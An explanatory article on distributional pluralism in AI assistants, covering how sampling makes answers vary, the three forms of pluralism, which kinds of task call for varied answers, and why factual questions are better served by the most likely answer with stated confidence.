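# Distributional pluralism and when varied answers from an AI assistant are appropriate

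## How an assistant's answers vary and what distributional pluralism means

A language model has distributional pluralism when it gives each possible answer to a question about as often as a chosen group of people would. If half of a city's residents want more car-free streets, a model that represents the city in this way supports them in about half of the conversations in which someone asks, and takes other positions in the rest. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term, along with Overton pluralism and steerable pluralism. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, and the paper starts from the fact that people's values differ, even over a single task.

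Chance affects almost everything a language model writes, so an AI assistant such as ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question, whether or not anyone has thought about how its answers should vary. Most users would find this odd, because they don't suppose that the next person who asks might get the opposite answer by chance.

### How a model draws its words

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words.) Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. The model gives raw scores of 1.2 to "all", 0.9 to "the", 0.1 to "your" and −0.5 to "that". The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities of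 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The model then picks one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text. A reply of several hundred words takes several hundred such draws, and a different early draw changes the probabilities for all the later ones.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens these probabilities before the draw. The program divides every score by the temperature τ, so that word *i* with score *u* gets the probability

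$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At 10 the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. Temperature never changes how the words rank. A low setting pushes the model towards always writing the most probable word, and a high one pushes it towards an even split. Neither is the same as matching a population in which 50% of people hold one view and 20% hold another.

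The same prompt often produces different texts even at a temperature of 0, where the program always takes the most likely word. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which engineers gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 runs placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The texts differed because a server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size, which varies with traffic, affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different total, which can change which of two almost equally likely words ranks first. Once the engineers had made the arithmetic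 independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Answers also vary because two people who type the same question rarely send the model the same text. The developer of an assistant normally places hidden instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's words, and the text also includes anything said earlier in the conversation.

The probabilities come from training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. A model with only this training is called a base model. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it on example requests with good responses, and then on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. Post-training consists of these later stages and newer training on answers that a program can check.

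When a question appears many times in the pretraining text with different answers, the model does best by giving each answer in proportion to how often it appears. Sorensen (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment*, a guest lecture at Stanford, described the pretraining objective as exactly distributional learning. The proportions are those of internet text, which differ from those of any electorate. Post-training mostly scores responses one at a time, without scoring the spread of answers, and it usually makes that spread narrower.

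### Variation across responses and variety within one

People use the word "diversity" for two different things here. Variation across responses is how much the answers differ when someone asks the same question a hundred times, each in a fresh conversation, and counts how often each answer comes back. Variety within one response is the range of positions a single reply lays out. A model can have either without the other. If everyone who asks about car-free streets gets the same reply listing three views, the reply has variety but there is no variation across responses. If the model instead endorses just one of the three views, picked at random each time, the answers vary across conversations, but someone who asks only once can't tell that they do.

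Counting answers takes some care because the same answer can be worded in many ways. The Feynman runs differed in wording but had nearly the same content, since Queens is part of New York City. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses a parser to extract the answer from each response. The probability of an answer is then the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that give it.

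The two kinds of diversity can differ sharply in a single model. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose between A and B with probabilities of 70% and 30%. In 200 separate runs it chose A every time. When they asked the same model to write out the distribution in one reply, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. A set of probabilities that a model writes out like this is a described distribution. The prompt supplied the numbers, so repeating them was easy, but it is striking that the model did not follow them when choosing.

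### The three forms of pluralism

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the research that followed the 2024 paper, illustrates all three forms with one invented question about whether the city should expand car-free streets. In the example, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current car access.

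A model with Overton pluralism presents all the reasonable answers in one response. Here it would give everyone who asked the case for a broad expansion, the case for exemptions (for deliveries, say), and the case for leaving things alone. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the general public regards as acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. They count an answer as correct if it can be conclusively verified, or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would accept it. The definition of Overton pluralism doesn't weight answers by their share of support, so the model would include the view that 20% hold alongside the view that 50% hold. This can create false balance if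 someone chooses the range of reasonable answers badly, and the paper suggests stating how much support or certainty each answer has.

A model has steerable pluralism if it faithfully takes a named perspective when asked to. In the streets example, the user tells the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, and the model consistently answers from that priority. The perspective could also be a school of moral philosophy or the outlook of a particular country. Wu and Bodhwani stress that a changed answer is little proof of faithful steering, because a model may respond to the mention of a group with a stereotype of it. They say that only independent evidence about what the group's members think can show that the steering was faithful. Developers also have to decide which perspectives to allow. Sorensen and colleagues give hate speech as an example of what developers might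 rule out.

A distributionally pluralistic model, finally, takes one position per response and lets the positions add up correctly over many responses. Of a thousand people who ask about the streets, about 500 get an answer in favour of broad expansion, 300 get one in favour of exemptions and 200 get one for the status quo. In the formal definition, the model is as likely to give response *y* to prompt *x* as the reference population *G* is:

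$$P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) \approx P_G(y \mid x)$$

The definition is incomplete until someone specifies the target population, *G*, and people disagree about which population that should be for a general assistant with users in every country. Even with a specified population, many open-ended questions have no record of how often people give each answer. Another problem is that if one person in ten holds a harmful opinion, a model that matches the population's proportions will express it in one response out of ten, unless the developer first screens out answers considered unreasonable.

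Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may be unable to satisfy all of these definitions at once, and Overton and distributional pluralism do conflict. A model that always lays out all three positions on car-free streets never answers as a typical resident would, by giving just one position, probably briefly.

### Generative calibration and stated confidence

The 2024 paper also describes a distributionally pluralistic model as "well-calibrated" to its population. In the older meaning of the term, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, extend this idea from forecasts to generated text. A model has what they call generative calibration if the pieces of information it generates with a probability of about *z* each make up, on average, a fraction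 *z* of naturally occurring language.

They measure calibration against text, but it can also be measured against other targets. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) defines a model as calibrated when a statistic of its outputs, such as the share that falls into a given class, equals a chosen value. In the broad sense, generative calibration means that a model produces each answer as often as that answer occurs in the world or in a population. Distributional pluralism is the case where the target is the distribution of answers in a group of people.

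Stated confidence is how certain a model says it is about an answer, in words or numbers, such as "probably" or "I'm 70% sure". As with a forecaster's predictions, about 70% of the answers that a model gives with 70% confidence should be correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes stated confidence from the model's internal probabilities and from behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer, and warns against treating any of these as a substitute for another. A model's internal probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse. Users can usually see only the stated confidence and the hedging.

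*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) considers a coin that lands heads more often than tails. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time. A model that imitates text will write "heads" as often as people write it in such a context, which may not be 70%, because people don't report events in proportion to how often they happen. A model that aims to predict the next toss correctly should answer "heads" every time. A model can also state that heads has a 70% chance. Wagner and Abend favour this last option for anyone who wants to learn about the coin, unless developers train a separate estimator for the purpose.

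The choice matters most to a person who asks once. Suppose one model always replies "70% A, 30% B", and another replies with just A in 70% of runs and just B in the rest. A researcher who runs each model a thousand times learns much the same from both. A person who asks the first model once sees the split, but three in ten of the second model's users receive B with no sign that it is the less common answer. They would have to keep asking in fresh conversations to estimate the split, and even a hundred repeats would leave a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

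"70% A" can be a described distribution (70% of people choose A) or a stated confidence (A is 70% likely to be true). On a factual question the two may be barely related, since most people can be wrong. On the question of what a city ought to do with its streets, a survey can establish how many people choose A but not how likely A is to be true.

### Measuring the distance from a population

To judge how well a model matches its target population, researchers need a number for the gap between two sets of probabilities. The commonest is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

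$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

Total variation distance runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. In the streets example, residents split 50%, 30% and 20%. If a model gives the same three answers in 80%, 15% and 5% of its runs, the differences are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15. Half their sum is 0.30, so 30% of the model's answers would have to change to match the residents. A model that always chose broad expansion would score 0.50. Sorensen and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon distance in their own tests. It is a similar measure that also runs from 0 to 1 when the logarithms are to base 2.

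A model can get a low score without containing any information about the city. One that ignored the question and picked among the three options with equal chances would score about 0.17 here, better than either of the others. The measure can also hide an omission. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70%, 20% and 10%, and a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, even though the model leaves out the answer given by one person in ten. Averaging across groups can hide larger errors. In another of their examples, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large second group prefer option A, but the model swaps the two percentages. The overall figure is 50% for both the people and the model, so the distance is zero, although it is 0.6 within each group.

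Chance, by contrast, increases the measured distance. Ten tosses of a fair coin have an average distance of about 0.12 from an even split, because they seldom divide equally. Arabi and colleagues therefore subtract the distance expected from a perfect sampler with the same number of draws and report only the excess.

### Where the authors would not want randomness

Sorensen and colleagues proposed distributional pluralism for uses such as creative work, piloting surveys, simulating populations and studying culture, not as a goal for every model. They add that its randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, such as in customer support. A customer who asks whether a shop takes returns after 30 days needs the shop's policy, whatever other shoppers think. But a pollster may ask the same assistant to imitate a thousand voters, and the definition of distributional pluralism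 doesn't specify how to tell which requests call for varied answers.

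## Which tasks call for varied answers

Some requests have one right answer, such as a question about a shop's returns policy. Others call for answers that differ, as when a pollster simulates a thousand voters, who should disagree. Most requests fall between the two. Whether an assistant's answers should vary depends on why the request has more than one possible answer. Four reasons are common: the model doesn't know the answer, several answers are correct, people disagree, or the user has asked for a random choice.

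### Four reasons for several answers

Suppose someone asks a model ten times where a minor chess tournament took place in 1954 and gets four different cities. The tournament took place in one city, so the different answers reflect only the model's uncertainty. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) argue that a model in this position should look the fact up or decline to answer.

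A model asked to name a desert animal may say a camel one time and a scorpion the next. Both answers are right, and the model can give either with full confidence. Variation does no harm here, and it helps if the user wants alternatives.

These two cases look alike from outside. To test whether existing measures of uncertainty can handle both, Goloburda and colleagues built 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one that accepts any of several answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one too vague to answer without asking the user what it means. They applied 16 methods of scoring confidence to the answers of five models. A score of 1 means that a method would throw out the wrong answers first, and 0 means that it does no better than throwing out answers at random. The models' stated confidence scored 0.61 on the single-answer questions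 but only 0.26 on those with several correct answers, where the other 15 methods also scored lower. A low confidence score may therefore reflect either ignorance or just a large number of correct answers.

People disagree about some questions, such as whether the city should have more car-free streets, and looking things up won't settle them. Researchers who pay people to label data encounter similar disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes labelling errors, which come from carelessness or misread instructions, from genuine differences in judgement. It cites an analysis of two public datasets in which people chose the better of two AI responses. The labellers disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. An assistant asked this kind of question should at least not present one view as the settled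 answer. Whether it should ever pick a view at random is much more contested, and a later section covers the arguments.

A user who asks for the roll of an imaginary die wants the variation itself, so the model should give each face with a probability of one in six. A model that gives every user a four has failed, even though four is a valid roll. The pollster's request calls for varied answers for the same reason, and also because people disagree and the pollster wants their views in the right proportions.

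Ambiguous questions do not call for varied answers. The answer to "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Tbilisi if the user means the country and Atlanta if they mean the US state, so the assistant should ask which one they mean rather than pick an answer at random.

### Eight categories of task

The most detailed attempt to sort requests in this way is *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, by Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026). They start from functional diversity, or differences that a user would find meaningful for the task. Two wordings of the same knock-knock joke have none. What counts as meaningful depends on the task, so they define it separately for eight categories of task.

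| Category | Example prompt | What may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Well-specified, one answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Only the wording |
| Underspecified, one answer wanted | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | Which correct answer the model gives |
| Random generation | Roll a make-believe 6-sided dice. | Which option comes up |
| Problem-solving, objective | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method, but not the result |
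| Problem-solving or design, subjective | Design a room for comfort and minimal energy consumption. | The solution and the approach |
| Encyclopedia inquiry | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | Creative elements such as theme, tone and genre |
| Advice or opinions | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The view or perspective |

The rows are ordered roughly from answers that someone can check to answers that nobody can. The first example is ambiguous, because Argentina is the largest Spanish-speaking country by area and Mexico is the largest by population. No row covers ignorance, since a model can lack knowledge in any of them. The last row, which was the largest category in the tests with 88 of 344 prompts, mixes two of the four reasons. A question about Mother's Day gifts has many good answers that hardly anyone would fight over,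 whereas people argue bitterly over political opinions, so a rule that suits one may not suit the other.

To check that the definitions match what people notice, Jain and colleagues had 22 annotators each mark the same 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as "same" or "different". Half judged only whether a user would find the two responses meaningfully different. The other half also saw the definition for the relevant category. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90. The pairs covered only seven categories, because several annotators said their maths wasn't good enough for the objective problems. Creative writing was the hardest to judge. Annotators without the definitions gave matching labels for it 74% of the time, compared with 99% for single-answer questions.

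These figures are rough because each category had only 15 pairs. The annotators judged only whether responses differed, so the study supports the last column of the table as an account of what people notice, but it can't show how much variety they want.

### Wording, method and answer

The right amount of variation may differ between levels of an answer, such as the method and the result. For example, a student finding the number of divisors of 196 could factorise it as 2² × 7² and calculate (2 + 1)(2 + 1) = 9, or list pairs such as 4 × 49 and count the distinct divisors. Either method is fine, and a student who didn't follow the first may welcome the second, but the answer must always be 9.

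Models tend to repeat the method as well as the answer. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked models ten times each to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Every response used Euclid's classical proof, although mathematicians know of at least 200 others. No single user would call this a mistake, but Kirsten and colleagues object that students never come across techniques that might help them with the next problem. They don't want models to maximise variety, and they accept that a standard answer is often the useful one.

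Similarly, two programs may differ in their text as long as they produce the same correct result, according to Dhingra's (2026) *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a framework for judging when variation is good. Dhingra is warier than Jain and colleagues about varied reasoning, because some of a model's different paths will contain errors. The two positions are compatible if "a different method" means a different valid method, though someone then has to check that it is valid.

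People who build software on language models also seem to think of consistency in levels. Participants interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) wanted the meaning or logic to stay the same while the style or phrasing could change.

Who sees the variation also matters. Dhingra points out that in open-ended conversation different users should get different responses, but each user expects the assistant to remain consistent with the preferences they have already expressed. Jain and colleagues tested a prompt in which a user asked for only one name for a baby son, because having several to choose from caused anxiety. GPT-4o suggested Kabir in one response and Rohan in another. Different users can get different suggestions, but a reply with ten names would ignore the request.

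### Classifying the prompt before varying the answer

The usual way to get more variety from a model is to give it a general instruction such as "Can you generate a different response?", whatever the task. Jain and colleagues instead have the model first assign the prompt to one of the eight categories, then give it an instruction for the kind of variety that suits that category. For creative writing, the instruction is to write new responses that change elements such as tone, genre and point of view. For a maths problem, it is to use a different strategy, with a reminder that there is only one correct answer. For a single-answer question, the wording may change slightly but the answer should stay the same. The assistant can then show the user one of the responses, picked at random or by some other criterion.

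They ran the 344 prompts through five models and took five responses per prompt under each method. Three of the models were commercial (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The other two were small open-weight models from Meta and Mistral, which anyone can download. All five are now well behind the best systems.

According to the paper's summary, the models gave about two different answers out of five on single-answer questions at higher temperatures or under the general instructions, but the results varied widely. When asked for a different response, GPT-4o averaged 2.2 different answers, Claude 1.6 and Gemini 1.3. Gemini did worst at the highest temperature, with 2.7. With the task-dependent instructions, all three commercial models averaged between 1.0 and 1.1.

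A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Nearly all of these prompts came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions designed to be hard for leading models, and GPT-4o gets fewer than 40% of them right. When asked which project won the 2014 ACM Software System Award, GPT-4o answered Apache Hadoop in one response and Eclipse in another, but the winner was Mach. An instruction that makes the model answer "Hadoop" five times hides a sign that it lacks the correct answer without supplying that answer. Accuracy mostly held steady or rose slightly under the new method, but when a model lacks the answer, its response should also make that clear.

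The method increased variety on tasks where, according to the table, answers may vary. With ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1, five responses from Claude to a request for advice contained 1.25 different views on average. A general request for five different responses raised this to 3.5, and the task-dependent version raised it to 4.3. On maths problems, asking Claude for "a different response" produced 1.4 methods on average, while asking for a different strategy produced 2.5. AI judges counted the views and methods. Such judges agreed closely with the human majority in the user study, but that study did not include maths.

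Distributional pluralism requires more than variety. The instructions call for different responses but don't specify how common each one should be. That is acceptable for riddles, which have no target population, but it would be wrong for a survey simulation, which the table doesn't list separately.

### When the classification is wrong

Every step after the first depends on choosing the right category. Claude chose correctly for 86% of the prompts, Gemini for 84% and GPT-4o for 82%, while the two open-weight models did so for 56% and 46%. People find the task easier, though not trivial. Two authors sorted 200 prompts independently and disagreed on 11.

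Some mistakes are harmless because neighbouring categories have nearly identical instructions, but others lead to wrong answers. Another test question is who first isolated cardiolipin, a fat found in heart muscle. The answer is M. C. Pangborn. Suppose the model puts this question in the same category as "Name one Spanish-speaking country". The second instruction will then include the false statement that the prompt has many correct answers, along with a request for five different ones. At most one of the five names can be right, so if the assistant shows each user one at random, at least four users in five will get a wrong name, probably without any hint of doubt.

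A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a question with many good answers as if it had only one. When asked for three influential people from the nineteenth century in the tests, GPT-4o named Charles Darwin, Queen Victoria and Karl Marx in one response and Abraham Lincoln, Florence Nightingale and Leo Tolstoy in another. Both answers are good, but a model instructed to keep its answer the same would give Darwin, Victoria and Marx to everyone who asked.

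The Mistral model was the worst classifier of the five, and its results are consistent with errors in both directions. On single-answer questions, it averaged 1.15 different answers when simply asked for a different response, and 1.57 with the task-dependent instruction, which should have kept the answer fixed. On prompts with many correct answers, the task-dependent instruction reduced its variety from 4.9 different answers to 4.3. Misclassification is the most likely cause, though a small model may also just follow longer instructions badly.

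The first kind of mistake is worse for the person asking. Someone who gets a wrong name for the discoverer of cardiolipin has no reason to ask again, but someone bored by Darwin, Victoria and Marx can ask for three other people. Kirsten and colleagues tested such requests by having models write about well-known members of six professions. Ten separate responses to the same prompt named between 1.9 and 4 different people on average, and every model named more when asked for someone else in follow-up turns.

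The second kind of mistake is easy to miss because it matters only across thousands of users. A hundred responses about a famous physicist covered only about 6% of the names on Wikipedia's list of physicists, and Einstein dominated. Each reader gets a good article about Einstein and can't see the narrowness from a single conversation.

### Requests that belong in several categories

The two-step method gives each prompt one label, but a request may need fixed content in one respect and variety in another. Dhingra therefore asks which aims a request involves and divides those aims into four contexts. In the epistemic context, the aim is correct facts and sound reasoning, so variation in substance counts as error. In the safety context, the model should keep to its limits however someone phrases the request, so variation is again a fault. In the interactional context, the aims are usefulness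 and engagement, as in brainstorming, and variation mostly helps. In the societal context, the aim is fair representation, so uniformity is a fault. For example, a model that gives every unnamed character a majority background leaves other people out.

Dhingra's main example is the question "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" Three of the contexts apply at once. Every response should give the same medical facts, including how drugs interact, and keep to the same safety limits, which rule out dangerous doses and unverified treatments. Within those bounds, the user should hear about a range of options, such as medicines and therapy.

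In the taxonomy of Jain and colleagues, this question would probably count as advice. The instruction for advice is to give responses with different viewpoints, because there are "many possible subjective responses", and it doesn't require the drug interactions to stay the same across responses. Only the encyclopedia category has an instruction to stay within credible references. A developer could easily add one to the advice category, but a single label for the whole prompt doesn't show that it is needed.

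Here, a single reply should include the varied answers, because a person in pain who asks only once might otherwise hear about medicines but not therapy.

Dhingra's framework is a set of distinctions that is not supported by experiments. It also includes no rule for which aim should take priority when they conflict. For example, a medical model that ignores a patient's age and race may avoid stereotypes but can also make worse diagnoses, because age and race are sometimes clinically relevant.

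### When the category is unclear

A prompt's topic alone is often not enough to identify its category. Jain and colleagues compared their taxonomy with the types of ChatGPT use that Chatterji and colleagues (2025) identified, and found that "seeking information" spans four of the taxonomy's eight categories, from single-answer questions to advice. For prompts that fit no category or several, they suggest that the model either choose one that applies or return to its default behaviour. The default isn't neutral, however, because its spread of answers is a by-product of the model's training.

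An assistant can decide whether to ask a clarifying question by comparing the possible answers. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, call a question ambiguous if its valid answers can't all be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta are correct for different Georgias, so the assistant should ask which one the user means. "Where is the Colosseum?" can be answered with Rome, Italy or Europe, which are all true together, so a clarifying question would only waste the user's time. Suggestions for organising a desk also differ but are compatible, so the assistant should just answer.

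This test doesn't account for differences of opinion. "Yes" and "no" are conflicting answers to whether the city should have more car-free streets, but everyone understands the question, so asking what the user means won't help. An assistant therefore has to determine whether answers conflict because the question is ambiguous or because people disagree.

Detecting ambiguity is also hard in practice. When Lee and colleagues directly asked a mid-sized model from 2024 about factual questions without supporting documents, it caught almost no ambiguous ones and scored 4 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Instructions about ambiguity raised the score to 45, and a system they trained reached 61. Current assistants are far stronger than that model and may well do better.

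Disagreement among a model's sampled answers is an unreliable sign that a question is ambiguous, as *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) explains. A model that lacks knowledge may give the same guess for two different meanings, which hides the ambiguity. It may also answer differently when only the phrasing changes, which suggests ambiguity where there is none. Nahum and colleagues instead have the model list possible meanings of the question without answering any of them. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, this method scored 63 at detecting ambiguity, against 61 for methods that compare answers. It used much less computation, but neither score is high enough to rely on.

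When a question is ambiguous, an assistant can answer the most likely reading and say which one it assumed. Nahum and colleagues mention the question of whose face is on the ten-dollar bill. The user most likely means the American bill, although Canada and Australia have ten-dollar notes too. The assistant can name Alexander Hamilton and add that this is the US bill, which takes a few extra words and corrects any misunderstanding at once. Asking first is worth the delay where a wrong guess could do harm, as with the dose of a drug that comes in two strengths.

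When it is unclear whether a question has one answer or many, treating it as having one is safer, because a false fact does more harm than a repeated suggestion. In the same reply, the assistant can offer to give alternatives if the user wants them. This works for recommending books and birthday presents but not for contested opinions, where a fixed answer gives the same view to everyone who asks.

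## Why factual questions call for one best answer and stated uncertainty

Suppose a model isn't sure where a 1954 chess tournament took place. It could always name the city it considers most likely, or it could draw a city at random from its own probabilities, which is roughly what ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 does. Either way, it could also say how sure it is. Always naming the most likely city gets more answers right than drawing at random.

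### What random answers cost

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B a probability of 30%. Suppose also that these figures are well calibrated, so that over many such questions A turns out to be true 70% of the time. A model that always answers A is then right 70% of the time. A model that draws its answer at random is right if it draws A and A is true, or if it draws B and B is true:

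$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

Sampling therefore lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points. It also makes the model inconsistent, because two people who ask the same question get different answers with a probability of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. The sampling model is also wrong 42% of the time. The two figures match because, for a calibrated model, the correct answer has the same probability distribution as another sampled answer.

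The same reasoning works for any number of possible answers. Call their probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, with *p*₁ the largest. Always giving the top answer has an error rate of 1 − *p*₁, while sampling has an error rate of 1 − Σ*p*ᵢ². The sum of squares lies between two limits:

$$p_1^2 \;\le\; \sum_i p_i^2 \;\le\; p_1$$

The upper limit means that sampling is never more accurate than giving the top answer. The lower limit shows how much worse it can get:

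$$1-\sum_i p_i^2 \;\le\; 1-p_1^2 \;=\; (1+p_1)(1-p_1) \;\le\; 2(1-p_1)$$

Sampling at most doubles the error rate compared with always giving the more likely answer. In the 70/30 case, the rate rises from 30% to 42%, a factor of 1.4. When the model is nearly certain, the rate almost doubles. With 99% on A and 1% on B, it rises from 1% to 1.98%. With an even split, sampling doesn't change the error rate because both answers are equally likely to be right.

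All this assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated. Suppose the model gives A 70% and B 30%, but A is true in only 40% of such cases and B in the other 60%. Always answering A is then right 40% of the time, while sampling is right 46% of the time (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6). Sampling does better here only because the model's probability for A is too high. If the probabilities were corrected, the best answer would be B, which is right 60% of the time.

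A better argument for sampling is that it spreads the errors out, but telling everyone how likely the answer is to be true guards against the same mass error without reducing accuracy. Suppose a thousand people ask a question and answer A is 70% likely to be true. If A is false, a model that always answers A misleads all of them, whereas sampling gives about 300 of them the right answer, and somebody may notice the conflict. If A is true, sampling misleads about 300 people who would otherwise have received the right answer. On average, sampling misleads 420 people, compared with 300 if the model always answers A.

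The conclusion reverses if the goal is to reproduce what people say. If 70% of a population answers A and 30% answers B, a model that always answers A has a total variation distance of 0.30 from the population. If the model instead samples A and B in those proportions, the distance approaches zero over many responses. Answering B is then not a mistake, even if B is false. For example, a quiz writer who wants to simulate an audience needs some of its members to say that the capital of Australia is Sydney, whereas a pupil who asks for the capital needs the correct answer, Canberra.

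### Passing the doubt on

If an assistant answers a factual question with only "A", the user can't tell whether the model's confidence was 70% or 99%. A randomly sampled answer also hides this, and it is sometimes one with a lower probability under the model. "Probably A, about 70%" gives the user the best guess and a reason to check it if much depends on the answer.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, treat stating uncertainty as a matter of honesty. They propose defining a hallucination as a confident error, meaning false information given without suitable qualification. Under this definition, a wrong answer given with the right amount of doubt is a hypothesis for the user to check. They say the doubt a model expresses should match how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. A model can meet this standard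 and still be wrong if it would confidently repeat the same false answer every time. They call such cases "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix.

A model that states its uncertainty can give users correct answers that it would withhold if it declined whenever it was unsure. Models are poor at telling which of their answers are wrong, even when their confidence is right on average. For example, a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers to doubt. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time. In 71% of random pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, it was more confident in the correct one, which is within the usual range in published studies. To cut its errors to 5% by declining, it had to withhold 52% of its correct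 answers. Even at 85% of pairs, the top of that range, it had to withhold about 28%.

One objection is that people like decisive answers and find constant hedging tiresome. Yona and colleagues reply that an assistant can hedge only the date or line of code that is uncertain. This seems right for long replies, but in a one-line answer the hedge has to cover the main claim.

Grading rules may be a bigger obstacle. For questions with a single answer, Goloburda and colleagues had their judge model mark a reply incorrect if it offered several candidates, such as "maybe X or Y", and any of them was wrong. The rule stops a model from earning credit by listing every possibility. But it also makes "probably A, possibly B" incorrect when A is true, so a model tuned to score well under such a rule learns to leave B out, though it could still answer "A, about 70%" and pass.

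### Repeated answers as a measure of confidence

A model needs to estimate its confidence before it can state it, and random sampling is useful for this as long as users don't see the individual replies. A program can ask the model the same question many times, group the replies by answer, and show the user only the most common answer and its frequency. In the 70/30 case, A is the most common answer in 21 replies about 97% of the time, so nearly every user gets the best guess. The observed frequency will typically be within about ten percentage points of 70%. Researchers call this agreement between a model's own answers self-consistency.

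*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, drawing 50 answers per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Agreement among a model's answers to a question predicted correctness only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the science results, and in 48% of those the answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and about as accurate.

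These models are old, and step-by-step reasoning improves the figures. When the mini model reasoned before answering, 28% of its high-agreement science answers were wrong. The problem remains because frequency measures how strongly a model leans towards an answer, and a model with a misconception leans towards the same wrong answer every time. Asking a second company's model helps only partly, because in an exploratory check GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain.

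Drawing dozens of answers also takes a lot of compute, so it would help if a model could describe its own spread of answers in one reply. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a model's summary captures that spread. A judge model fills in missing words in fresh answers, once using the summary and once using 50 sampled answers. If its predictions are the same both times, the summary has captured the whole spread. Even reasoning models did badly when they had to describe their spread directly, but they produced faithful summaries when they were given a sample of their own answers to summarise.

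A compromise that takes less computation is to ask the model for a probability for each candidate answer, and to average a few of these distributions. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) tried this on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro and reports better confidence scores than plain answer frequency gave, with relatively little computation. Combining single confidence figures from repeated runs did worse than plain frequency.

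### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence by giving 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asking for a probability with each answer. The questions ranged from multi-step calculations to the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026, which a model could only guess. The study used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and the score rewards honest probabilities. A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.21 if it always states 70%, 0.25 if it states 50%, and 0.30 if it states 100%.

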